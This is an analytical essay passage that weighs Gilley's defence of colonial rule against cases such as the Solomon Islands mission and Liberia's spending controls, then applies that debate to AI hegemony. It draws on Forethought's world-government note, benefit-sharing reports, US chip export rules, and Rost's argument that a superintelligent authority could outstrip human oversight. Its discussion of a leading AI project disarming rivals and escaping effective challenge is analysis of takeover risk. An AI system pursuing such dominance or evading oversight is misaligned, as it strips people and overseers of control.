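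Two invasions in 1979 show how hard it is to rescue people without governing them, since the killing may resume if the rescuers leave early. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million Cambodians in less than four years. They had also destroyed most of the Cambodian state, so Vietnam installed a new government and kept its army there for a decade. Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda and withdrew its troops within about two years. Uganda's next government fought a civil war that probably killed more than 100,000 people.

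Some philosophers think it is wrong to violate rights for ordinary gains but permissible when respecting them would mean catastrophe. On this view, higher wages could never justify foreign rule, but stopping mass murder or enslavement might. That matches what most people would say about Cambodia. But nobody can say exactly how bad things must be before foreign rule is justified, and the people who want to rule are usually the ones who decide. King Leopold won international recognition for his Congo partly by promising to fight the slave trade there. The slave trade was real, but he then built a regime of forced labour.

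A catastrophe also justifies only what is needed to end it. Britain conquered the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria, in 1903. The caliphate held a vast number of slaves, and the Habe woman whom Gilley quotes had good reason to welcome its defeat. But Britain did not completely outlaw slavery there until 1936, and it governed the region until 1960. Ending slavery might have justified the conquest, but it can't justify the 33 years in which Britain tolerated slavery or the 24 years it ruled after abolishing it.

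The catastrophe argument therefore gives limited support to defenses of colonial rule based on living standards, because even a large rise in average income or height is different from ending a massacre.

### Borrowed methods and leased islands

Gilley wants much more than emergency rescue. He proposes that poor countries copy the way colonial governments worked, and that Western states take over functions such as criminal justice or public finance in weak states and build new colonies on leased land.

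The first proposal involves little or no foreign rule. Gilley's best example is the port of Jakarta, where Indonesia dismissed 6,000 corrupt or inefficient customs inspectors in 1985 and hired a Swiss company, SGS, to do their work. Indonesia took back partial control in 1991 and full control in 1997, and Gilley reports that its exports boomed. Honest customs checks probably helped, though Indonesia also devalued its currency sharply in 1986, which made its exports cheaper.

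The word "colonial" seems to add little here, since Switzerland had no colonies and Indonesia chose the company, paid it and later replaced it. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Gilley's view that many poor countries lack the capacity to govern themselves, because a government needs some of that capacity to hire a foreign company and hold it to its contract.

For the third proposal, Gilley borrows from the economist Paul Romer, who suggested in 2009 that poor countries lease empty land to rich ones, which would build and govern "charter cities" there. Big Think's *The Good Colonialism* quotes a summary in which such cities attract so much private investment that poor countries no longer need aid. The plan has a moral advantage over conquest, because everyone who lives in the city would have chosen to move there. Romer's model is Hong Kong, but Britain took Hong Kong Island in a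 war and later obtained the surrounding territory on a 99-year lease from a Chinese government too weak to refuse.

Gilley suggests that Guinea-Bissau lease the island of Galinhas to Portugal for about ninety years at $1 a year. Portuguese sovereignty would be "absolute", and Portugal would admit a certain number of Guinea-Bissau's residents each year. Foreign aid of $10 million to $20 million a year would pay for basic infrastructure. He describes the island as sixty square miles and uninhabited, with room for the country's whole population.

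Both descriptions are wrong. The 2009 census counted 1,633 people on Galinhas. They would come under Portuguese rule without having moved anywhere, which removes the plan's main moral advantage. The island's area is about 19 square miles, and Guinea-Bissau had nearly two million people when Gilley wrote, so housing them all there would make Galinhas almost twice as crowded as Macau.

A better choice of island would fix those problems, but it would not answer the objection that Sahar Khan makes in Cato Unbound's *Libertarians Shouldn’t Accept the Case for Colonialism* (2017). The residents of a charter city would come from poor countries, while rich countries would choose its leaders. Moving to a city shows that someone prefers it to home, but the residents' children will not have made that choice, and ninety years is long enough for several generations. Letting residents elect the government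 after, say, ten years would answer most of this objection, but it would also weaken the foreign guarantee that is supposed to attract investors.

Ending such a scheme early can be expensive. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that let private investors, rather than a foreign state, set many of the rules in special zones. Its Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the company behind one zone, Próspera, claimed nearly $11 billion in compensation, about a third of the country's annual output.

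### Consent or compliance

Gilley says that colonialism can return "only with the consent of the colonized". But he also says that, at least at first, the intervening state will show that its rule is legitimate through its ability to "win compliance from key actors and get the job done", not through a plebiscite or the support of broadly representative groups.

These two conditions are very different. An army that occupies a capital and persuades the police chief to cooperate has won compliance from a key actor, and most successful conquests would meet that condition. In his reply to critics, Gilley admits that consent is "a tall order" but says he requires it to be consistent with the colonial past, which he thinks was largely consensual. If colonial conquest counts as consensual, requiring consent rules out very little.

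Gilley doesn't require a vote because, he argues, intervention becomes necessary only where people can't hold their government to account. That may be true during the first weeks of a collapse. But East Timor held a referendum in 1999 during a campaign of militia violence, and almost all registered voters took part. Sierra Leone held elections in 2002 while foreigners were helping to run its police, and Liberia held elections in 2005 while foreigners were helping to run its public finances. Gilley praises both arrangements and quotes a journalist in Sierra Leone and a shopkeeper in Liberia as evidence that people there supported them. He could instead have required that voters approve or reject such arrangements within, say, two years.

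Gilley's better proposal, which he calls "colonialism for hire", adopts Hechter's idea of a market in government services. The host country would pay the foreign administrators and renegotiate their contract from time to time, much as Genoa did with its *podestà*. The remaining danger is that an unpopular government could hire foreigners to protect it from its own people.

### The mission in Solomon Islands

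Solomon Islands, a Pacific country that Britain governed from 1893 to 1978, came close to collapse between 1998 and 2003. According to the NZ Herald, fighting between militias killed more than 100 people and drove about 40,000 from their homes, and the finance minister signed cheques at gunpoint. In July 2003 the cabinet asked its neighbours for help. The National Parliament then approved the mission by passing the *Facilitation of International Assistance Act 2003*. The vote was unanimous, according to an Australian government submission in the Nautilus Institute's *Legal mandate*. The Australian-led Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) began with about 300 police officers and 1,800 soldiers from around the Pacific.

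These foreigners had some of the powers of a colonial government. The Act gave them all the powers of the local police and let them use whatever force was reasonably necessary to keep order. The *Agreement between Solomon Islands, Australia, New Zealand, Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa* (2003), in the Pacific Islands Treaty Series, made the senior Australian police officer a deputy commissioner of the local force and let foreign officers join it without swearing allegiance. It also barred local courts from trying members of the mission for anything they did on duty.

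However, the government could send a letter ordering the whole force to leave within three months. Parliament could also review the mission every year and cancel its legal basis by a resolution that took effect after 21 days. Although Solomon Islanders could not sue the foreign police, their representatives could expel them, a power no colony had over its governor.

Hayward-Jones (2014), in *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands*, put Australia's spending on the mission from 2003 to 2013 at A$2.64 billion in 2013 prices. That is about US$2 billion at the exchange rate when Gilley wrote, which is probably how he got his figure. Australia spent roughly A$5,000 for each Solomon Islander, and 83 per cent of the money went to policing and justice.

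The early results were impressive. Within three months the mission had collected some 3,700 guns, and by 2013 the economy had grown by more than 80 per cent in real terms. The country also became far more dependent on aid:

| | Before the mission | During the mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment, share of national output** | 4.5% (1996) | about 20% (average from 2005) |
| **Aid from all countries, relative to national income** | 22% (2001) | 61% (2010) |
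| **Australian aid per head** | US$58 (2002) | US$410 (2012) |

The two improvements overlap because the investment figure includes projects that donors paid for. Most of the economic gains went to the capital, Honiara, but most people live in the countryside.

Hayward-Jones thinks the mission to Solomon Islands lasted too long, largely because nobody in Australia was willing to take the hard decision to end it. Haque and Porter, who had both worked on Solomon Islands, reply that leaving early would probably have led to more violence. They cite a World Bank estimate that the conflict had cost the country 134 per cent of a year's output, and they note that small, remote islands usually rely on aid. They are right to consider the risk of renewed fighting, but that risk was surely lower in 2010 than in 2003, and Hayward-Jones notes that Australia accepted similar risks in Papua New Guinea without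 sending a mission.

#### Did Solomon Islanders accept it?

RNZ's *RAMSI support drops slightly in yearly survey* (2008) reports that 90 per cent of respondents to the mission's annual survey supported its presence in 2007 and 86 per cent did in 2008. On the island of Malaita, support fell from 87 to 76 per cent. Australia's Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs heard that the overall figure was again 86 per cent in 2013. Manasseh Sogavare, the prime minister in 2007, said the survey lacked credibility, and RNZ reported that the mission had commissioned it. But it covered more than 5,000 people, which makes it much better evidence than anything available for most colonies.

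Frank Kabui, a former judge, thought parts of the 2003 Act were unconstitutional, and he had given up his own registered gun under it. He decided not to challenge the Act in court because "we all needed RAMSI in 2003", as he wrote in a letter printed in the National Parliament of Solomon Islands' *Inquiry into the Facilitation of International Assistance Notice*. His decision was more than compliance, since he had considered whether the mission was lawful and knew how to oppose it.

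Sogavare's government was much more hostile. His foreign minister complained that the mission acted as a "parallel government", according to Scoop's *RAMSI Review To Improve Partnership*. Sogavare insisted in Scoop's *FIAA Review Is Our Sovereign Right* that Parliament could review the mission's legal basis. He never used the clause that would have expelled it, and he lost office in December 2007. The mission stayed for almost ten more years, until June 2017, according to RNZ's *Solomon Islands* (2017), contrary to Gilley's claim that the Australians "headed home" at the first sign of local opposition.

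A country's right to expel a foreign mission becomes harder to use as the country comes to depend on the mission. In 2010 half of Solomon Islanders believed that law and order would break down if the foreigners left, so a prime minister who expelled the mission would have taken a great risk. Still, a government that has this right, even if using it is risky, is in a stronger position than a colony, which has no such right.

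#### Too colonial, or not colonial enough?

Gilley thinks such missions fail when foreigners have too little control, and there is some evidence for this in Solomon Islands. The mission there had no authority to reform politics, and politicians largely ignored the auditors it had helped to train. The auditor general produced reports in 2010, but nobody presented any of them to Parliament.

But more foreign control would probably have made two problems worse. Australian and New Zealand officials took front-line jobs in the finance ministry, which Hayward-Jones thinks probably left local officials with less chance to learn the work. The Diplomat (2023) also criticises the mission for rebuilding the central state while overlooking chiefs and provincial governments.

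Hayward-Jones also thinks the country's leaders would have been highly unlikely to agree to serious political reform. This is a general problem for Gilley's second proposal, which would give outsiders enough power to change a corrupt political system but also require the consent of a country whose leaders often benefit from that system. An intervention limited to what those leaders will accept may be too weak to reform anything, and one that goes further loses the consent that was supposed to distinguish it from conquest.

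The peace has been only partly successful. The Strategist's *22 years after RAMSI, Solomon Islands social, political fractures persist* attributes continuing unrest, including riots in Honiara in 2021, to unresolved disputes over land and regional inequality. The Solomon Islands Gazette's *International Assistance Notice* (2021) shows that the government asked Australia for help again under the same Act on 24 November that year. The protesters wanted the prime minister, Sogavare, to resign. An invitation from a government is therefore imperfect evidence of what its people want, particularly when the foreigners will protect that government from its opponents.

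### Shared control of Liberia's spending

Foreigners held narrower powers in Liberia. After a civil war, the country agreed in September 2005 to the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). The program placed foreign experts in the finance ministry, the central bank and the main state companies, where major payments needed their signature as well as a Liberian official's. The experts could stop a minister from spending public money improperly, but they could not pass laws or command the police.

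Liberia's consent was weaker than that of Solomon Islands, because an unelected transitional government signed the agreement under heavy pressure from donors. Liberians elected Ellen Johnson Sirleaf as president two months later. Gilley says Sirleaf was sceptical of the programme at first but came to champion it, and that Liberians generally welcomed it. The programme had ended by 2010.

Gilley gives no figures for the programme's cost or its effect on corruption, so his account shows that it was popular but not that it worked. Liberia's finances improved in those years. But the war had ended, the United Nations had lifted its bans on Liberian timber and diamonds, and the country had a more capable president, so it is hard to say how much the second signature contributed.

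Gilley wants to call arrangements like these colonialism. Weltman defines colonialism as bringing another group under control without its consent, which would exclude the mission in Solomon Islands and make Liberia a borderline case. These arrangements also differed from colonial rule in practice. Both countries kept their own legislatures and held elections while the foreigners were there, and the foreigners controlled only some parts of government. A colonial governor was usually responsible for all of it, and only the government that appointed him could recall him.

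The Solomon Islands mission also differed from colonial rule in its funding. Colonial governments paid for themselves largely by taxing their subjects, while Australia paid about 95 per cent of the mission's cost. At the same cost per head, a mission in Guinea-Bissau would cost roughly US$700 million a year, more than thirty times the annual aid that Gilley wants to redirect to Galinhas. Gilley is right that few rich countries would volunteer. A mission that cost them less would have to tax the inhabitants, which would make it more like a colony.

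### Apology and reparations

Even if colonial rule left a country better off on the whole, its former rulers could still owe an apology, because people apologise for particular things they did. In 2013 Britain expressed regret for the torture of detainees in Kenya during the Mau Mau war and agreed to pay £19.9 million, including legal costs, to settle the claims of 5,228 people. Average heights in Kenya had risen under British rule, but that did not excuse British officers who tortured people.

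The same applies to reparations for a particular loss. If a colonial government takes a farm worth £1,000 from one family and builds a port there that makes the district's merchants £5,000 richer, the district gains £4,000, but the family is still owed £1,000. If the port also raised the family's own income, the government might fairly deduct something from what it owes them. But colonial subjects had usually already paid taxes towards such projects, as Indians did for their railways, so counting the benefits as compensation would make them pay twice.

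A net benefit would defeat a different claim, that colonial rule made a whole country poorer and its former ruler should make up the lost income. That claim requires an estimate of what the country's income would have been without colonial rule, and reasonable estimates for India disagree on whether it would have been higher or lower. Claims for the return of a specific sum or object don't require such an estimate. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs in exchange for recognising its independence, an amount it later reduced to 90 million. Historians can establish what Haiti paid without deciding whether French rule had been good for it.

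Most of the people whom colonial governments wronged are dead, so their descendants have to explain why they are owed compensation. They can say that they inherited the claim, as they might have inherited a farm. This avoids Parfit's puzzle about people who would not exist without colonial rule, because heirs don't have to show that they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. The argument works best where there are records of who lost what. Without records, a payment to the country's present government may never reach the right families.

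Ypi thinks an old injustice can lapse over time, but only if political arrangements come to reflect the wronged group's will and the effects of the original wrong disappear. On this view, prosperity alone would not end the group's claim, since a rich community can still live under terms it never accepted.

Weltman's cosmopolitans have another reason to send money to poor countries, which is that they think the rich should share with the poor whatever the history between them. Ethiopia would therefore receive help although Europeans barely colonised it, while Singapore, a former colony that is now rich, would receive none. This duty doesn't replace reparations. A Kenyan who survived torture under British rule and later became rich would have no claim to help based on poverty, but would still have a claim to reparations from Britain.

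## Whether material gains from AI hegemony could answer the self-determination objection

A state or coalition with AI hegemony would control far more capable AI than anyone else. It could set terms for other peoples and offer them new medicines, higher incomes and protection in return. No country holds this position today, though the United States leads in AI and its government intends to keep the lead. The argument for accepting AI hegemony would resemble Gilley's argument for colonial rule, but its defenders could promise much more than railways and clinics.

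### Who promises what

The most direct proposal comes from *AGI and World Government* (2026), an exploratory note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. The note considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If AGI quickly led to much more capable systems, the project might become a world government in practice. It could automate nearly all of the economy, build an army very fast and disarm every other military power without bloodshed.

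Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run such a project, under an interim agreement that its members renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Countries outside the coalition would receive "major benefits" and credible reassurance that nobody would violate their sovereignty later. The main reason for offering these is that excluded countries might otherwise steal the AI, skip safety precautions to catch up, or attack.

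Outsiders would get little say, and Forethought gives three reasons. The United States would be unlikely to join a project that every country governed. Expanding representation from hundreds of millions of people to 8 billion would add far less moral diversity than expanding it from one ruler to a hundred million. And in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

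The argument about diversity treats people as sources of moral views and leaves out their claim to take part in decisions that bind them. The survey serves as a test of readiness for self-government. Mill applied such a test to India, and Resolution 1514 rejected it. Forethought's version ranks survey answers rather than civilisations, and giving autocracies a share of control over AGI would be dangerous. But excluding those countries would also deny a say to the people in them who oppose strongman rule.

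Researchers call the more general idea "benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's benefits. The report identifies three motives for it: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to develop and regulate technology for themselves, and the strategic interests of the leading states. A leading state could share profits, access to finished AI systems, or the resources for building AI, such as computer chips and training.

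The actual American offer consists mostly of sales. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies whose products American diplomats will offer to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. "SI" in American documents means AI, because the US government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

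Qatar may import up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, under a deal described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). In return, Qatar must meet security requirements, including checks on who uses the chips, and American officials will monitor its compliance.

Aid is small by comparison. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States launched the partnership in June with more than 20 supporting countries and $50 million in foreign assistance. The chips in the Qatar deal are worth hundreds of times as much.

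China made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and promised to help poorer countries with AI infrastructure and products. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission is to make sure AI "benefits everyone". Dennis and colleagues quote all these promises. The companies' statements include no amounts or dates, and other countries could not enforce them.

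### Strategic sharing and its critics

A leading state might share benefits in return for something it wants. Dennis and colleagues describe a bargain in which countries get access to AI if they follow international safety rules. One model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Sharing could also make losing the race for advanced AI less harmful, so that countries that are behind have less reason to take risks to catch up. Sharing money makes losing easier to accept, but sharing technology can bring a lagging country close enough to the leader that it decides to race after all.

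The American analysts Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should pursue such bargains more deliberately, using its export programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

A leader can share benefits without sharing power. A yearly payment leaves the leader in control, while a vote on how the leader uses its best AI would make the recipient more powerful, so a leader that shares for strategic reasons will usually prefer to share money.

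In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing to reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China. They point to similar promises in the past. Poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research but usually did not get the resulting products in exchange, and space exploration was supposed to benefit all humankind but left most countries behind. Both examples are good reasons to doubt promises that nobody enforces.

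AI products have spread more widely than that record would suggest. In January 2025 ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, though not in some areas of Ukraine. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages of technological development. But people can use AI products without having influence over them. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it.

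Some opponents of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fear that the first country to build it might permanently stop anyone else from doing so. The first nuclear powers used a treaty to discourage other countries from getting the bomb, but a block on superintelligence would be a greater restriction, because superintelligence would be a means of inventing almost everything else. The fear is reasonable if the technology turns out as powerful as Forethought thinks it could, since Forethought lists stopping rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force among the things the leading project might do.

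### The case for accepting the gains

Neither Forethought nor Dennis and colleagues ask whether the benefits of AI would justify political control over the countries that receive them. The case and three tests below are this report's own analysis, applying the debate over colonial rule to AI.

The material gains from AI hegemony could be far larger than any that colonial governments produced. Indian income per head rose by 14 per cent in 190 years under British rule, on Ferguson's figures. Some economists think AI could take over enough work to speed up growth dramatically within a decade. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and an economy that doubled in ten years could lift most of them out of poverty if they got even a modest share of the growth.

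The gains from AI hegemony would include health and security as well as income. A cure for malaria would save children whose families barely appear in income statistics. AI could also detect epidemics early and defend hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks. The dominant country could provide these benefits without sending settlers, seizing farms or forcing anyone to work. Wong and Stilz would still object to its power, but most of the suffering that made colonial rule notorious would be absent.

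Both the size of the gains and who would get them are uncertain. Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the settler-mortality study, expects AI to have only a modest effect on growth. Dennis and colleagues warn that poorer countries could lose their advantage in labour-intensive work to automation. If AI-run factories abroad put a country's garment workers out of work, as British mills did to many Indian spinners, some of the promised benefits would only replace income lost to AI, and a defender of hegemony should count them as compensation.

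### Can the gain come without the rule?

Contact with the outside world could have brought some of colonialism's benefits without colonial government, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's income in some future year depends on its access to the best AI as follows:

| Arrangement | Income | Gain over no access |
|---|---|---|
| **No access** | 140 | 0 |
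| **Licensed access, no political control** | 260 | 120 |
| **Hegemony** | 300 | 160 |

Hegemony accounts for only 40 of the 160 difference between 300 and 140, though a defender might credit it with the whole amount. The country could have had the other 120 by buying access to AI, as it buys aircraft or medicines. The 40 might come from ending wars between neighbours, or from replacing corrupt officials with software that doesn't take bribes.

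The leading country may refuse to sell access without control. People would then have to choose between 140 and 300, and they might sensibly accept control to get 300. But their choice wouldn't show that hegemony produced the extra 120, because the leader could have supplied access without control. Similarly, if a pharmacist sold insulin only to customers who let him run their households, it would still be the insulin that kept them alive.

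Some conditions have a better justification. A model that can help design a biological weapon may be too dangerous to sell without checks on who uses it. But a supplier can make those checks without controlling the buyer's courts, taxes or elections. The Qatar deal has conditions of this kind, which limit what Qatar may do with American chips but otherwise leave its government alone.

At present, people can get many of the benefits of AI without accepting anyone's rule, because some companies publish models that anyone can download and run. Dennis and colleagues report that one of these, Meta's Llama 3.1, was already widely available worldwide in January 2025. The value of this alternative depends on how far such models trail the best closed ones. If the gap were three months, for example, a country that accepted hegemony to get better AI would get it only three months sooner.

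Downloadable models may not always be a good alternative. Running a large model takes many expensive chips, and nobody is obliged to publish the next one. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, as in Forethought's scenario, even a three-month delay could be decisive. The 120 in the example would still come from access, but by then the leading country might be the only one able to provide it.

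### Can the country refuse or leave?

Bermudians can vote to end British rule, and the government of Solomon Islands could order the Australian-led mission to leave. A people that could refuse an AI hegemon's terms, and change its mind later, would be in a similar position. Its relationship with the hegemon might be unequal, but it would be exercising self-determination by choosing to stay.

Whether the hegemon has made an offer or a threat depends on what happens after a refusal. If the country in the example says no and still has the income of 140 it would have had anyway, the hegemon has made an offer. If the hegemon responds by blocking the country's trade and income falls to 110, it has made a threat. France did some of both in Guinea in 1958, when it ended its aid and its departing officials destroyed equipment.

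The United States already changes the terms of access to advanced chips without the agreement of the countries it affects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to be diverted elsewhere, and it wants to stop Chinese companies, among others, from using them to train AI. It may add more countries, and those that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

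A government may decide who buys its country's technology, and Brazil still makes its own laws, so this is not colonial rule. The threat against countries that tolerate evasion goes further, because it presses them to police companies on their own territory as Washington wants. The rule also exempts chips for American companies in the five countries if those companies report what they have, so a Malaysian firm will find it harder to get chips than an American firm in Malaysia. In Qatar, too, two thirds of the chips under the new deal are for data centres that American companies run.

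Dependence can make a right to leave worth less every year. Suppose the country in the example accepts licensed access, and after ten years its hospitals, tax office and banks all run on foreign AI. If the supplier then cuts off access, the country's income might fall to 120, below the 140 it would have had without signing, because it no longer has the staff to do the work. Dennis and colleagues give the same warning about leading states that break their promises. They add that a supplier could deepen dependence by banning customers from developing rival models or using another company's servers.

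Some kinds of sharing leave a country much freer than others:

| What the country receives | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|
| **Use of AI on the supplier's servers** | Service can stop at once |
| **A downloaded model** | Copies keep working but grow outdated |
| **Chips and trained staff** | Both remain, though chips wear out |
| **A share of profits** | Future payments stop, past ones remain |

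A country that wants to stay free to leave should therefore prefer downloaded models and its own trained staff, even if access to foreign servers is cheaper and somewhat better. In the example, it might accept an income of 250 instead of 260 to keep that freedom. Leading states have the opposite incentive, since a service they can switch off gives them more influence.

Governments and their people may also want different things. A dictator might welcome foreign AI because it helps him watch his opponents, just as an unpopular government could hire foreign police. His consent would be even weaker evidence of what his people accept than the invitation from Solomon Islands was.

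### Who judges whether the hegemon kept its promise?

Under colonial trusteeship, the colonial power judged its own conduct. An AI hegemon could agree to let someone else judge it, but the further ahead the hegemon is, the less power that judge would have over it.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines this problem for a superintelligent AI with legal authority over humans. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, in which domination depends on whether people can effectively challenge their rulers' decisions. The usual remedy is to reform the institution by limiting its mandate or replacing its officials. Those reforms don't remove the cause if the domination comes from a permanent gap in ability, and a legal right to overrule the AI does little to help if nobody can use it.

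Rost also argues that a large enough gap makes separate safeguards fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a better one because they and their advisers understand monetary policy well enough to tell when it has gone wrong. Overseers who can't understand an institution's reasons also can't judge its performance or challenge it effectively.

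The following example applies this to relations between states, which Rost doesn't do. Suppose a hegemon promises a small country its best medical AI but supplies a weaker version. Today the country could ask its own experts to test the model, take the dispute to an arbitrator, or join other countries in imposing a penalty. If the hegemon's AI were far better than everyone else's, that one advantage could make all three safeguards fail. The experts and the arbitrator might not notice that the model was the weaker version, and the other countries might be too weak to punish the hegemon.

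The hegemon could also take credit for gains it had not produced. When its customers complained, it could say that their incomes would be 100 rather than 140 without its help. Economic historians have struggled to establish what Indian incomes would have been without British rule, even with two centuries of records. A small country would have to answer the same kind of question while the hegemon controlled the best economic models and much of the data.

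The analogy between states and a superintelligence is limited because the hegemon's leaders would still be human. Other people could understand their motives, and officials who disapproved could leak evidence. The hegemon's voters might also object if it broke its word. These are real checks, but foreigners would depend on those officials and voters to use them. Mill thought the distant public of a ruling country was a very poor protector of its dependencies.

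Pettit's standard may also be too broad. If a wide enough gap in power amounts to domination, the United States already dominates many small countries it has never tried to govern. It seems better to treat domination as a matter of degree. A country is less dominated when it has allies, its own supply of chips, or a good model that nobody can switch off. A hegemon that wanted to reassure such a country could help it get these things.

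Timing matters for the same reason, since a treaty with penalties works only while other countries can impose them. Forethought says that reassurances about sovereignty should be credible, but its brief note doesn't explain how they could stay credible once the project can disarm every other army. Forethought's recommended interim agreement has the same weakness, because a coalition that no longer needs its partners could refuse to renegotiate. Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus gave up the office after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who expected him to and could have punished him if he hadn't.

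The hegemon could instead build its promise into the AI by training it to refuse any order that violated another country's sovereignty. That would help if outsiders could check the training and nobody could reverse it. By default, though, Forethought expects the project's governing board to have the final say over how its AI behaves, so the board could remove the protection.

Other countries should therefore try to secure any lasting benefits before the gap becomes wide. A promise of a tenth of the profits in 2045 depends on the hegemon's goodwill that year, while chips, trained engineers and downloaded models are useful from the day they arrive. But a would-be hegemon will be reluctant to hand these over, because they also help countries build their own advanced AI.

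### Where the colonial comparison fails

The comparison with colonial rule is in some respects unfair to AI hegemony. A leading country could influence others without taking their land or taxes, and their parliaments and courts could keep working. Its help might reach people already alive, whereas the Javanese villagers who grew sugar for the Dutch never saw the towns that later benefited. It could also ask for consent in a referendum, which colonial governments rarely did. If it used its lead only to sell good products, calling it colonial would be an exaggeration.

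In other respects the comparison makes AI hegemony look safer than it would be. Colonial governments relied on local clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. A government that used AI for its office work and machines for its fighting would not have to worry about strikes or mutinies. It would have less reason to force people to work, but also less reason to listen to them or keep them healthy.

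Colonial empires also had rivals. Millions of people could compare British rule with French or Chinese rule, and some moved from one to another. After 1945, colonial subjects could look to other powers for support against their rulers, as Cabral's guerrillas did. Under a worldwide AI hegemony, people would have no rival power to move to or ask for support. Most colonies became independent partly because their rulers had grown weaker. A hegemon whose AI kept improving might never weaken in that way.

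### The argument from catastrophe

The best reply on behalf of AI hegemony concerns safety much more than income. If several countries race to build superintelligence, each has a reason to neglect safety, and one mistake could kill people everywhere. Once many countries have very capable AI, one of them may also use it to make a biological weapon. A single leader far ahead of the rest could slow down without being overtaken and could stop others from building dangerous systems. Even a philosopher who thinks higher wages could never justify foreign control might accept some control to prevent human extinction.

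The argument from preventing a catastrophe is much stronger than the one from material gains, but it supports less than full hegemony. It might justify limiting the most dangerous training and inspecting data centres, somewhat as nuclear inspectors visit reactors, but it wouldn't justify deciding how another country taxes its people or runs its schools. The control should also end when the danger does, which again raises the problem of enforcing a promise against a country that no longer has any equals in power.

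Hegemony is also not the only alternative to a race. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues had earlier predicted that the race would end in extinction or irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, they propose that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Their plan deliberately adopts "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy one another's computing power.

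That plan also has serious risks. Public research would help reckless developers as well as careful ones, and a system of mutual threats can fail through accident or misjudgement. But it would leave many countries strong enough to make others keep their promises. Trying to achieve hegemony could also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Forethought expects that excluded countries might steal models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes.

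Much depends on what the leading country does with its lead. An American lead could give the United States time to make AI safe, but only if its government chose to use the time that way. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*). Less than two weeks earlier he had told the United Nations that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). In the same speech he rejected global control of the technology and promised to encourage it rather than restrain it.
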